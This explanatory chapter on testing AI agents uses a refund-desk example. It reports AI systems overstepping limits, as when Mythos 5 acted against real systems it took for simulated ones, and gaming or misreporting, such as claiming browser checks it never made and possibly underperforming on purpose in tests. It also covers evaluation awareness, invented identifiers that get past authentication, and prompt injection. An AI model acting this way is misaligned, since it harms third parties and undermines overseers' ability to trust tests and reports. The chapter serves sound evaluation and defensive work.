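In July Anthropic judged these incidents closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models had been misinformed and mostly described their surroundings as simulated. By September it attributed part of what happened to recklessness and biased reasoning about the evidence. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the original run, making it clearer that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies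 of the model that saw each tool result alone were also much more likely to recognise a real system. These experiments are better evidence than the model's own statements, which were the main basis for the July view.

Fixing the connection would have prevented these four incidents, but probably not all similar ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testers had also seen its models go beyond the intended limits of a test.

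Anthropic's earlier tests had given no warning of behaviour this severe. None had combined mixed signs of whether the setting was real or simulated with a task that could not be solved within its permitted limits. Anthropic has since built such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30%. The newer models misbehaved only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions about real systems from the 30% figure. Test recognition, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes results from the most cautious environments harder to interpret.

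Before a run, testers can check isolation by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's machine and confirming that the attempt fails. They can also name the systems included in the exercise, which none of the four prompts did, and watch the network while the agent works. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the old transcripts, the new ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning persuaded it that the systems were simulated. A network log would have recorded the outside connections regardless of what the model wrote.

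## How memory, updates and the test itself change behaviour

Suppose the shop isolates its tests properly, runs 3,000 simulated refunds without a failure and deploys the agent. Six months later, the result may no longer apply because the agent's memory, model or tools have changed. It may not have applied on the first day either, if the agent behaved differently during testing because it recognised the test.

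### Four kinds of adaptation

Most deployed agents don't retrain themselves on what they encounter, although many people believe they do. The model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stay the same from one refund to the next. The change is usually in the text the model receives, though somebody occasionally replaces the model or a tool.

| Kind of adaptation | Example at the refund desk | What happens to the weights | How long it lasts |
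|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting within a run | The agent tries £30.60 after the payment service rejects £34.00 | Nothing | Until the run ends |
| Stored memory | The agent saves a note, and the harness adds it to later runs | Nothing | Until somebody deletes the note |
| Replacement of the model or tools | The company that hosts the model retires it, or `get_order` starts to return the amount paid | A new model has different weights | Until the next replacement |
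| Training after release | Developers train the model further on logged refunds | They change | Until developers go back to the old weights |

Adjustment within a run happens during the test, so testing whole runs already covers it. The other three can happen after the test but before a customer writes in.

The shop may not know when its model is replaced. If its code requests the "latest" version of a hosted model, the agent can change without any action by the shop. Requesting a fixed version prevents this until the host withdraws that version.

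Developers who train a model after its release usually do so in a separate round, using collected examples, and release the result as a new version. The shop can treat that version like any other replacement. An agent that updated its weights after every refund would be much harder to test, because the model would keep changing after it passed.

### One remembered exception

Memory needs the closest attention, because one saved note can lead the agent to save others like it. Suppose a customer returns an unopened toaster on day 34, four days late, and explains that the courier left it with a neighbour who was away. The agent passes the case to a clerk, who approves the refund. The agent then saves a note: "Unopened toaster, day 34: refund approved, customer couldn't collect the parcel in time."

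Two weeks later, a customer asks to return an unopened lamp on day 38, after a holiday. The harness searches the memory for similar cases and adds the toaster note to the model's input. The model would probably have refused without that note, but it grants the refund and saves a second note: "Unopened lamp, day 38: refunded, customer was away." When a third customer writes on day 52 and mentions a busy month at work, the input contains two precedents for a refund, only the first of which records a person's decision.

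After a few months the desk may in effect have a 50-day return period that nobody chose. The model, prompt, tools and written policy are the same as before, and the shop's version-control system shows no changes.

The six boundary tests for the 30-day rule would probably miss this. If the harness starts each test with an empty memory, the agent correctly refuses to refund the unopened box on day 31. It may also refuse with the live memory loaded, because the test message doesn't mention an absence, so the harness doesn't retrieve the notes. The agent gives the wrong refund only when the note is in memory and a customer tells a similar story. Testing every combination of notes isn't practical, since 20 notes that can each be present or absent give about a million possible memories.

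A tester can still cover the likely cases by running the tests twice, once with an empty memory and once with a recent copy of the live memory. The harness has to restore the copy after every test. Otherwise a note saved in test 17 can change the result of test 18, and the outcome depends on the order of the tests.

Planting a note is a more direct check. One customer's exception shouldn't change another customer's refund, which is a metamorphic relation, as described earlier. The tester can run the lamp complaint 20 times each with and without the toaster note. If the agent pays in 2 runs without the note and 15 with it, the note is almost certainly the cause.

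Deleting the toaster note doesn't fully repair the agent, because the lamp note remains. To trace such a chain, the shop needs to log which notes were in the input when the agent wrote each new one. The shop could also let only clerks add exceptions to the memory, so that the agent doesn't treat its own decisions as precedents.

### When a test result expires

A regression test on ordinary software starts from a change that somebody made. With an agent the tester also has to ask whether anything changed that nobody made deliberately, a question that few of the papers collected by Mirto and colleagues take as their main subject. One practical answer is to write an expiry condition next to each result:

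```
Result:      no failures in 3,000 simulated refunds, 1 December 2026
Applies to:  model version, prompt 14, three tools, policy text,
             memory copy of 30 November
Expires if:  the model, prompt, policy text or any tool changes
             the memory gains more than 50 notes
             over 5% of complaints are of a kind the test left out
             six months pass
```

The limits of 50 notes, 5% and six months are judgement calls, and a shop that pays larger refunds might choose lower ones. The six-month limit covers changes that nobody noticed.

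Replacing the model can also make the test out of date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next, partly because newer models notice artificial details that older ones missed.

The shop doesn't always have to repeat all 3,000 runs when a result expires. If it changes only `search_policy`, it can use the old trajectories to find the complaints where the agent used that tool and rerun those first. But the agent chooses its own steps, so it may start using the changed tool on other complaints too. After a change of model or prompt, the old trajectories don't show which complaints to rerun first.

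### Choosing a subset of tests

Researchers have tried to find subsets of tasks that give nearly the same result as a full benchmark. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen selection strategies, including random choice, on ten agent benchmarks. They used published results for 12 to 101 agents per benchmark, so they could compare each estimate with the agent's full score without running any agents. The strategies chose tasks without using any results, relying only on information such as the tasks' descriptions and labels.

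Category partition, an established software testing technique, was the best method overall for estimating success rates. It sorts tasks into groups by features such as type, length and whether the text contains an error report, then takes one task from each group in turn until the subset is full. Running GPT 5.2 Codex on 100 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, selected this way, cost $47 instead of $225, and the estimated success rate differed from the full score by 0.8 percentage points. Across 13 agents, the median error was 1.8 points, compared with 3.3 for random selection.

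The savings are harder to get on τ-bench's airline tasks, the benchmark most like a refund desk. With 10 of the 50 tasks, the median error ranged from 4 to 17 points depending on the strategy, and was 13 points for category partition. Each of the ten tasks is worth 10 points, so no strategy can be very precise. One strategy had a median error of only 4 points, but its error varied a lot between agents. Many of the airline tasks also have faulty answer keys, and Asgari and colleagues used the published scores without correcting them.

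A team that wants to find failures needs a different subset. A language model rated the difficulty of each SWE-bench task on several factors, and agents failed a median of 53 of the 100 hardest tasks, compared with 27 when the tasks were chosen at random. But the success rate on the hardest tasks differed from the rate on the full benchmark by 26 percentage points. Those 100 tasks also cost more to run, with a median total of $80.

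Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, chose tasks based on what the agent did in a recent full run. They grouped the tasks by outcome and deleted phrases that revealed it, such as "tests passed". They then used software to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, so that similar trajectories were close together, and to select the tasks nearest the centre of each group.

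The researchers tested this on 31,779 trajectories from 58 runs of coding agents. Using a 10% subset reduced token use by about 90%, and the median error stayed below 5 points.

A team deciding whether to release an update should also look at the worst case. When small subsets of tasks were drawn at random within each outcome group, the worst error was up to 14 points for a typical draw and up to 35 for the unluckiest. The trajectory method avoids unlucky draws because it always selects the same tasks from the same data. Its worst-case error was 38% to 46% lower than that of an unlucky draw at the 95th percentile, but only 4% to 11% lower than that of a typical draw, which would reduce an error of 14 points to about 13.

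These errors are large compared with the changes a regression test often has to detect, so an update that makes the agent one point worse could easily go unnoticed. Running both versions on the same subset may help, because some of the error will be the same for both and cancel out. However, Asgari and colleagues measured the error in each agent's score, not in the difference between two versions' scores.

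A subset of tests chosen to estimate average performance may also leave out rare cases with serious consequences. The shop should therefore run its tests for strangers' orders and double payments after every change, and save money by running only some of the tests for ordinary refunds.

### Behaving alike in tests and in use

Even a full set of fresh runs on the exact configuration in use can mislead, because a test predicts behaviour in use only if the system behaves the same way in both. The fraud model nearly always does, because a claim in the test set has the same fields as a new claim. An agent receives much more text, and some of it may reveal that it is being tested. Clues could include a customer called Test User, a database with only twelve orders or a payment service that replies instantly.

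Test recognition, which researchers usually call evaluation awareness, affects the result only in combination with a change in behaviour. Suppose the agent makes a wrong refund at rate *a* when it takes a conversation for real, and at rate *b* when it suspects a test. It suspects a test in a share *s* of test conversations and a share *u* of real ones. If suspicion has the same effect in both places, then

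error rate in use − error rate in the test = (*s* − *u*) × (*a* − *b*).

Suppose an agent suspects a test in 80% of test conversations and 10% of real ones. It gives wrong refunds in 1% of conversations when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. The test will show wrong refunds in 1.8% of conversations, but the rate in use will be 4.6%. The gap disappears if the agent's error rate is the same whether or not it suspects a test, or if it suspects a test equally often in both settings. If the agent makes more mistakes when it suspects a test, the test makes it look worse than it is.

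Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a system that passed tests by recognising them. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected an official emissions test from signals such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the difference by measuring emissions while driving the cars on ordinary roads.

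Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test detection as rules. Investigators could find those rules in the engine software, work out which signals triggered them and require the company to remove them. A language model learns what tests look like from its training, so investigators have no such rules to find. It can also recognise a test designed after its training ended, because it can respond to any detail that seems artificial. The method that exposed Volkswagen still works, though, because testers can compare an agent's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in real use.

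### How often models recognise tests

The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from one. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which Needham and colleagues asked nine models about 1,000 transcripts, half of them from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. People scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts, so many of those tests must have been easy to spot. All the models answered "test" too often.

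*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards doesn't show whether it recognised the test during the task. The question itself may make the model suspect that it was being tested.

Researchers can instead search the reasoning a model wrote during the task for signs that it recognised the test. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that recognition, measured this way, rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Such counts are a lower bound. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, and that outside researchers often see only part of that reasoning.

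A third method is to train a probe, which is a small classifier, on the numbers a model computes internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. This shows that the models contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that they use it.

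The figures for models from late 2026 are much higher. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model could consider this possibility and then dismiss it, so the figure doesn't measure belief. It also covers only the test. If the model considered the same possibility in 96% of real conversations, *s* and *u* would be equal, and recognition would create no gap.

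Anthropic published a lower figure for Mythos 5.2 because it measured something narrower. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed transcripts from automated audits, and a judge decided whether recognising the test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to trust the safety results less, or in which direction to adjust them.

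OpenAI's models show the same trend. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most useful study of how models behave in tests and in real use is from OpenAI, which has records of both. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar real situations. The test checked whether an agent respected warnings it came across while working, and the real cases came from anonymised logs of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

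Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models wrote that they were in a test far more often in test cases (57.0% to 83.7%) than in real ones (4.6% to 23.5%). But all six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, so a company that relied on the test would have thought its agents less safe than they were.

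Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told about the test. Telling them they were being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling them the test's correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose lowered it. In the unaltered test, models that worked out the right purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for models that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

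A similar mistake could happen at the refund desk. Suppose `get_order` returns "Do not refund: the bank is already returning this payment." An agent that takes this for an ordinary warning will stop, but one that suspects a prompt-injection test may ignore it as planted text and pay the customer a second time.

The test cases only roughly matched the real cases, and six models from one company are a small sample. But the experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers altered the stated purpose and saw the behaviour change. OpenAI also found that models that did better in the test tended to do better in use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though its percentages were wrong.

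Other studies find that recognising a test has little effect by itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of the compliance gap, which is the difference in how readily a model complies depending on whether it thinks it is being observed. Only five of the 25 models studied had a gap above 1%.

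Some models behave better when they suspect a test. When Anthropic altered the internal numbers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress thoughts about tests, the model in some cases became more likely to take harmful actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour also increased when researchers removed recognition of the test, and decreased when they added it.

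The newest models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task they could finish by cheating, then added one line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
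| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also said that the benchmark measured behaviour, so it may have worked by hinting at the test's purpose. That would fit Hsu and Arnesen's result.

The evidence suggests that recognising a test often doesn't change a model's behaviour, and that any effect depends on the model and on what it infers the tester wants. The effect is hard to correct for because a shop doesn't know whether it raised or lowered a given result. Tests of ability have the same problem. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that a model could deliberately perform badly in a test of dangerous skills.

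*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

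Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing in the test was real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognised the test.

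### Realistic tests and monitoring in use

More realistic tests reduce *s*, the share of test conversations in which the agent suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could tell these scenarios from real use only slightly better than chance. But those models are from 2025, and Mythos 5.2 may recognise the same scenarios as artificial.

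OpenAI builds tests from real conversations. It removes identifying details, stops a conversation partway and has a new model continue from that point. When the agent calls a tool, another language model writes the reply, based on a saved copy of the files and on the tool calls recorded in the original session. This lets the agent make calls that weren't in the original session, but any inconsistency in the simulated replies can still reveal to the agent that it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't run such tests, because the conversations are private.

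The refund desk is in a better position, since the shop owns the complaints it receives. It can replay last month's messages against a copy of the order database from the same week, with the date set to match. It can also run each complaint with and without a line saying that the conversation is a test, and check whether the refund changes. If the line changes the agent's decisions, the test results are probably a poor guide to how the agent behaves in real use. If the decisions stay the same, that is weaker evidence that the results are reliable, because the agent may have recognised the test in both versions.

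Monitoring models in use avoids the problem of artificial tests because the conversations are real. However, OpenAI says that its monitors miss some misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that models are difficult to compare when users and tasks keep changing. It adds that safeguards that block a bad action also hide what the agent would have done next. To look for rare failures, OpenAI has other agents use a large amount of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. These searches have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

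The shop would learn most by judging a random sample of real conversations by the same standard as the test. If wrong refunds occurred in 1.8% of test conversations but occur in 4.6% of real ones, the shop needs to check about 300 real conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It will already have issued the wrong refunds in that sample, about 14 of them.

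## What conventional tests still cover in the code around the model

Ordinary code could have stopped some of those 14 wrong refunds. The harness and the payment service check each payment the model requests before making it. These checks follow conditions that programmers wrote, so testers can use unit tests, boundary values and other methods for rule-based software. The main obstacle is that this code works on model output, which varies from run to run, so testers replace the model during these tests.

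### Two tests without a model

A substitute model can be a few lines of code that return prepared replies in order. The harness handles them exactly as it would handle a real model's output. The first test for the refund agent gives the harness two bad replies before a good one:

```
replies = [
    call("issue_refnd",  order="5127", amount=30.60),   # no such tool
    call("issue_refund", order="5127"),                 # amount missing
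    call("issue_refund", order="5127", amount=30.60),   # correct
    "I've refunded £30.60 to your card."
]
bank = FakeBank(order="5127", paid=30.60)
history = run_agent(Scripted(replies), bank)

require: history contains 2 error messages
require: bank.payments == [("5127", 30.60)]
```

The test fails if the harness crashes on the misspelled name, guesses the missing amount or pays twice. It takes milliseconds and gives the same result every time, so the team doesn't need 3,000 runs. It doesn't show whether a real model would correct its call after receiving the error messages, because the script's third call is correct whatever the harness replies.

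The second test is for a limit that should hold whatever the model asks. The shop must never refund more than the customer paid.

```
amounts = [-100, 0, 0.01, 30.59, 30.60, 30.61, 34.00, 10^9, NaN, "all of it"]
for each sequence of one, two or three amounts:
    bank = FakeBank(order="5127", paid=30.60)
    run_agent(Scripted(one issue_refund call per amount), bank)
    require: every payment is greater than 0
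    require: the payments add up to no more than 30.60
```

Ten amounts give 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 sequences of up to three amounts, which a computer can run in seconds. The value −100 tests whether the code checks only for amounts that are too large. This matters because a payment service might treat a negative refund as a charge. `NaN` means "not a number", and Python's standard JSON parser accepts it. Because `NaN > 30.60` is false, code that rejects only amounts greater than 30.60 will let it through. The sequence 30.60, 30.60 tests for the double refund after a timeout.

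A permission check can be tested the same way. The script requests a refund on Bob's order while Alice is logged in, and the test passes only if no money moves. The harness has to take the customer's identity from the login, because the model could write anything in a `customer_id` field. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, describes measurements on τ-bench in which models invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks.

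Test recognition can't affect any of these results, since there is no model to recognise the test.

### Which bad replies to script

Real bug reports are a good source of bad model replies to use in tests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, read 3,037 actively discussed bug reports from four agent projects and found 255 in which the failure occurred only when the model behaved in a particular way and the harness code handled that behaviour badly. Testing only the model or only the harness could miss such a bug.

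The session crashed in 71 of the 255 cases. One crash in LangChain, a library for building agents, happened because the model opened with a greeting, "Assistant, how can I help you today?", where the parser expected a structured answer. A script that returns this greeting reproduces the crash every time, while a real model might not repeat it for a long time.

Silent errors were the largest group, with 108 cases. In one, OpenAI's Codex condensed a long history into a summary that left out the agent's earlier edits, and the agent started again with a new plan. In another, the agent reported making checks in a browser, but it had no access to the relevant tools and the log contained no such calls. A script can replay both situations, but the harness won't raise an error in either, so the tester has to know what to look for, such as whether the summary still lists the edited files.

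### What developers test

For *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 39 frameworks (libraries for building agents) and 439 applications built with them. They extracted about 127,000 test functions and classified random samples of 377 from the frameworks and 382 from the applications. The table lists the ten patterns they found, with examples from the refund desk. One test can use several patterns.

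| Pattern | Example at the refund desk | Frameworks | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion-based testing | Require a refund of exactly £30.60 | 81.5% | 72.9% |
| Parameterised testing | Run one test on days 29, 30 and 31 | 28.7% | 26.1% |
| Negative testing | Require an error for an unknown order | 27.4% | 22.9% |
| Test double | Replace the bank or the model with a stand-in | 23.9% | 20.5% |
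| Membership testing | Require that the reply contains "30.60" | 15.9% | 21.6% |
| Mock assertion | Require exactly one call to the stand-in bank | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Snapshot testing | Compare the output with a saved copy | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Value range analysis | Require a risk score between 0 and 1 | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Hyperparameter control | Set the temperature to zero | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| DeepEval, a library of model-based judges | Have a model judge whether the reply answers the complaint | 0.0% | 1.1% |

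Eight of the ten patterns come from older software or machine-learning practice. The other two, hyperparameter control and DeepEval, are the rarest, and developers adopted them specifically for variable model output.

Tools and supporting code, such as parsers and databases, accounted for 29.7% of framework tests and 39.2% of application tests. Models accounted for about 5% in both groups, and prompts for about 1%. In older machine-learning applications, 24% to 30% of tests cover the model.

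It makes sense to write most unit tests for the parts that give clear answers. Judging output with a model is also slow and can be expensive. In one benchmark, a strong judge cost nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations. Some teams probably evaluate their models in ways the study didn't count, since it covered only Python test functions in public projects. The figure for prompts is harder to defend, because if the host updates the model, the same prompt can start to produce different behaviour while tests with a scripted model all still pass. Hasan and colleagues recommend keeping a set of important prompts, each with the meaning of its expected answer, and running them against each new version of the model.

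### Faults planted on purpose

A test can run a line of code without checking its effect. Mutation testing checks whether the tests would fail if the code contained a mistake. A tool makes many copies of the code, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of these copies, called mutants, that make at least one test fail.

Suppose the refund limit is `refunded + amount ≤ paid`. One mutant changes `≤` to `<`, so the shop refuses a full refund of £30.60. The first test above catches this because it requires that refund, but the second misses it because it forbids only overpayments. Another mutant deletes the limit. The first test misses this change because it never requests an excessive refund, but the second catches it when the agent pays £34.00.

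Xiong and colleagues studied ten large agents and measured mutation scores for the harness code that depends on model output. On average, the projects' own tests ran 44% of the lines in this code and caught 34% of the mutants. About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran, and another 26% ran during tests without making any fail.

| Agent | Model-dependent lines covered | Mutants caught |
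|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.8% | 70.9% |
| OpenClaw | 56.7% | 53.2% |
| GPT Researcher | 10.7% | 4.5% |
| RD-Agent | 5.4% | 3.6% |

Kimi Code, a programming agent, has reusable helpers that build valid model replies and play out realistic sequences of tool calls. OpenClaw's tests also use many stand-ins, but its developers seem to assemble them separately for each case, so testing another variation takes a lot of work. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the difference between the two projects. Two projects are too few to establish that, but writing the helpers once takes little work compared with writing every test from scratch.

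In the same study's sample of 700 conditions that depend on model output, tests exercised every outcome of 15 of the 30 policy checks, but of only 9 of the 51 conditions that handle error recovery. Testers can force a policy check to return yes or no, but to test recovery they have to recreate the run that led to the error. The kettle refund depended on error-recovery code when the payment service rejected £34.00.

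Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for uncovered harness code. General test generators often give the code impossible inputs, such as a tool call without a required field. HarnessTester instructs the model to follow the formats and order of events that the parts of the harness require of one another, and lets it look up the relevant definitions.

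The researchers tested HarnessTester and existing test generators on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed. They gave each generator the location of the faulty code but no description of the fault. HarnessTester's tests exposed 43 of the bugs, compared with two for the best existing generators. Without the guidance on formats and sequences, it exposed 15. Even with the guidance, it missed 83% of the bugs, and another seven of its failing tests were false alarms.

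HarnessTester found 122 bugs in recent releases of the agents. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers confirmed 69 of those. The model usage cost about $82 in total, though people also had to inspect every failure. One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Its code removes passwords and similar secrets before saving a run's history, but it skipped any secret inside a list within another list, so an access token stayed readable in the saved file.

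### Several routes to the same power

The Browser Use bug is an example of a wider problem. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agents, including Browser Use. It reports that Browser Use's tests check whether secrets are removed from the results of actions, but the bug leaked them through the saved history.

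In 152 of the 157 projects, an agent could reach similar powers by more than one route, so a check on one route might not cover the others. If the shop added an `issue_voucher` tool, the limit inside `issue_refund` would still pass its tests even if the agent gave the kettle's owner £500 in vouchers. Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each control to the thing it protects. For the shop, that means one limit on the total value paid out per order, applied across all tools.

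Most of the projects had some tests, but few had tests for attacks on the agent.

| Kind of test | Projects with at least one |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or attack exercises | 78 (49.7%) |
| Prompt injection or other adversarial tests | 8 (5.1%) |

These counts make the projects look better tested than they are, because a single security test puts a project in the second row. Dai and colleagues found that tests rarely targeted boundary violations or failures spread over several tool calls. Their review covers only public code, so a company could have better private tests. The reviewers also didn't measure how often they agreed with one another.

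They recommend that every powerful action have a test that fails when somebody removes the required approval or permission check. This is mutation testing applied to the most important lines. At the refund desk, a developer would delete the ownership check, run the tests and expect the test with Alice and Bob's order to fail. If every test still passes, a later change could accidentally remove the check without anyone noticing.

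### Rules that run with the agent

A test examines the harness before release. A run-time check examines each action just before it takes effect, including actions that no test anticipated. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In this language, the refund limit would look like this:

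```
rule @refund_limit
trigger issue_refund
check exceeds_amount_paid
enforce stop
end
```

When the model requests a refund, AgentSpec intercepts the call and runs `exceeds_amount_paid`, an ordinary function that someone has to write and test. If the function returns true, AgentSpec stops the run. A rule can instead send the decision to a person, trigger a prepared action, or prompt the model to reconsider.

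Wang and colleagues tried the system on several kinds of agent. It intercepted more than 90% of unsafe programs written by a coding agent. In a simulated household, the agent without the rules carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in some categories, such as those likely to break things. With the rules on, it carried out none, but success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a condition took one to three milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a typical run. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test data, so these results are weaker evidence about dangers nobody has described.

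The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 write the rules. o1's rules for the household agent stopped about 96% of the risky cases, but some were crude. Given a vague instruction to prevent unsafe results from pouring liquids, o1 banned pouring altogether, so the agent couldn't water a plant. A rule for the coding agent protected only the configuration files named in its examples.

Rules also need maintenance. *AutoSpec* (2026) describes a tool that edits existing rules after people label past runs as safe or unsafe. The revised rules reached F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.98 for coding agents and 0.93 for household agents. A person can read each edit before accepting it, which is harder with a classifier trained on the same labels.

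### Proving a limit

The 1,110 sequences in the second test don't include a request for £12.47. Formal verification covers every possible amount by proving a statement about the code. Suppose all refunds on an order go through this function, where `refunded` starts at zero:

```
request(a):
    if a > 0 and refunded + a ≤ paid:
        pay a
        refunded = refunded + a
    else:
        reject
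```

`refunded` never exceeds `paid`. This is true at the start, because `refunded` is zero. If it is true before a request, it is also true afterward, because a rejected request changes nothing and an accepted one sets the total to `refunded + a`, which the function has already checked is no more than `paid`. It is therefore true after any number of requests.

The proof makes no assumption about how the model chooses *a*, so the limit holds even if the model is confused, controlled by an attacker or replaced by a random number generator. The proof does assume that the amount in `paid` is correct, the bank sends exactly what the function specifies, no two requests run at the same time, and no other tool pays out money. Conventional integration tests can check most of these assumptions.

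"Treat the customer fairly" can't be proved this way, because nobody has written it as a condition on tool calls and records. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between abstract requirements, which a model interprets, and concrete rules, which code can enforce. The shop can turn parts of fairness into rules, such as requiring an agent to search the policy before refusing a refund. But an agent could follow that rule and still refuse because it misread the customer's explanation. The ban on pouring is an example of a vague requirement turned into a rule too quickly.

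A rule that blocks actions also can't make the agent take an action it has missed. If the agent ignores a complaint from a customer who is owed £30.60, a payment limit won't get the customer that money.

### Soteria and verified plans

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by checking the agent's plan before it acts. People first turn the business policy into formal rules, with help from a language model. One airline rule requires the agent, before it cancels a booking, to confirm that no flight on that booking has departed. Another requires the refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the booking, so the model can't invent it.

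For each customer request, the model writes a plan as a diagram of states and tool calls. A program called Dafny then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. If the proof fails, the model receives the reason and can revise the plan up to eight times. While the agent works, a separate monitor checks every tool call against the same rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can see from the plan which steps are still open.

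The researchers tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.6. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

| Method | Airline success | Airline violations | Retail success | Retail violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 52.0% | 11 | 46.5% | 17 |
| AgentSpec | 56.0% | 7 | 37.7% | 13 |
| Soteria | 88.0% | 0 | 90.4% | 0 |

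Soteria had no violations with any of the four models. This result is less impressive because the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, and they corrected some rules and added missing ones while reviewing the results. The success rates are more informative. Even if violations are ignored, the unchecked agent completed only 64% of the airline tasks and 53.5% of the retail ones, so Soteria's plans seem to have helped the agent finish its work.

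The monitor provided most of the safety, because an agent can depart from a proven plan. In a separate comparison on the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with unverified plans and 10 when Dafny verified them. Adding ready-made plans for common procedures left 12 violations, and the count fell to zero only with the monitor.

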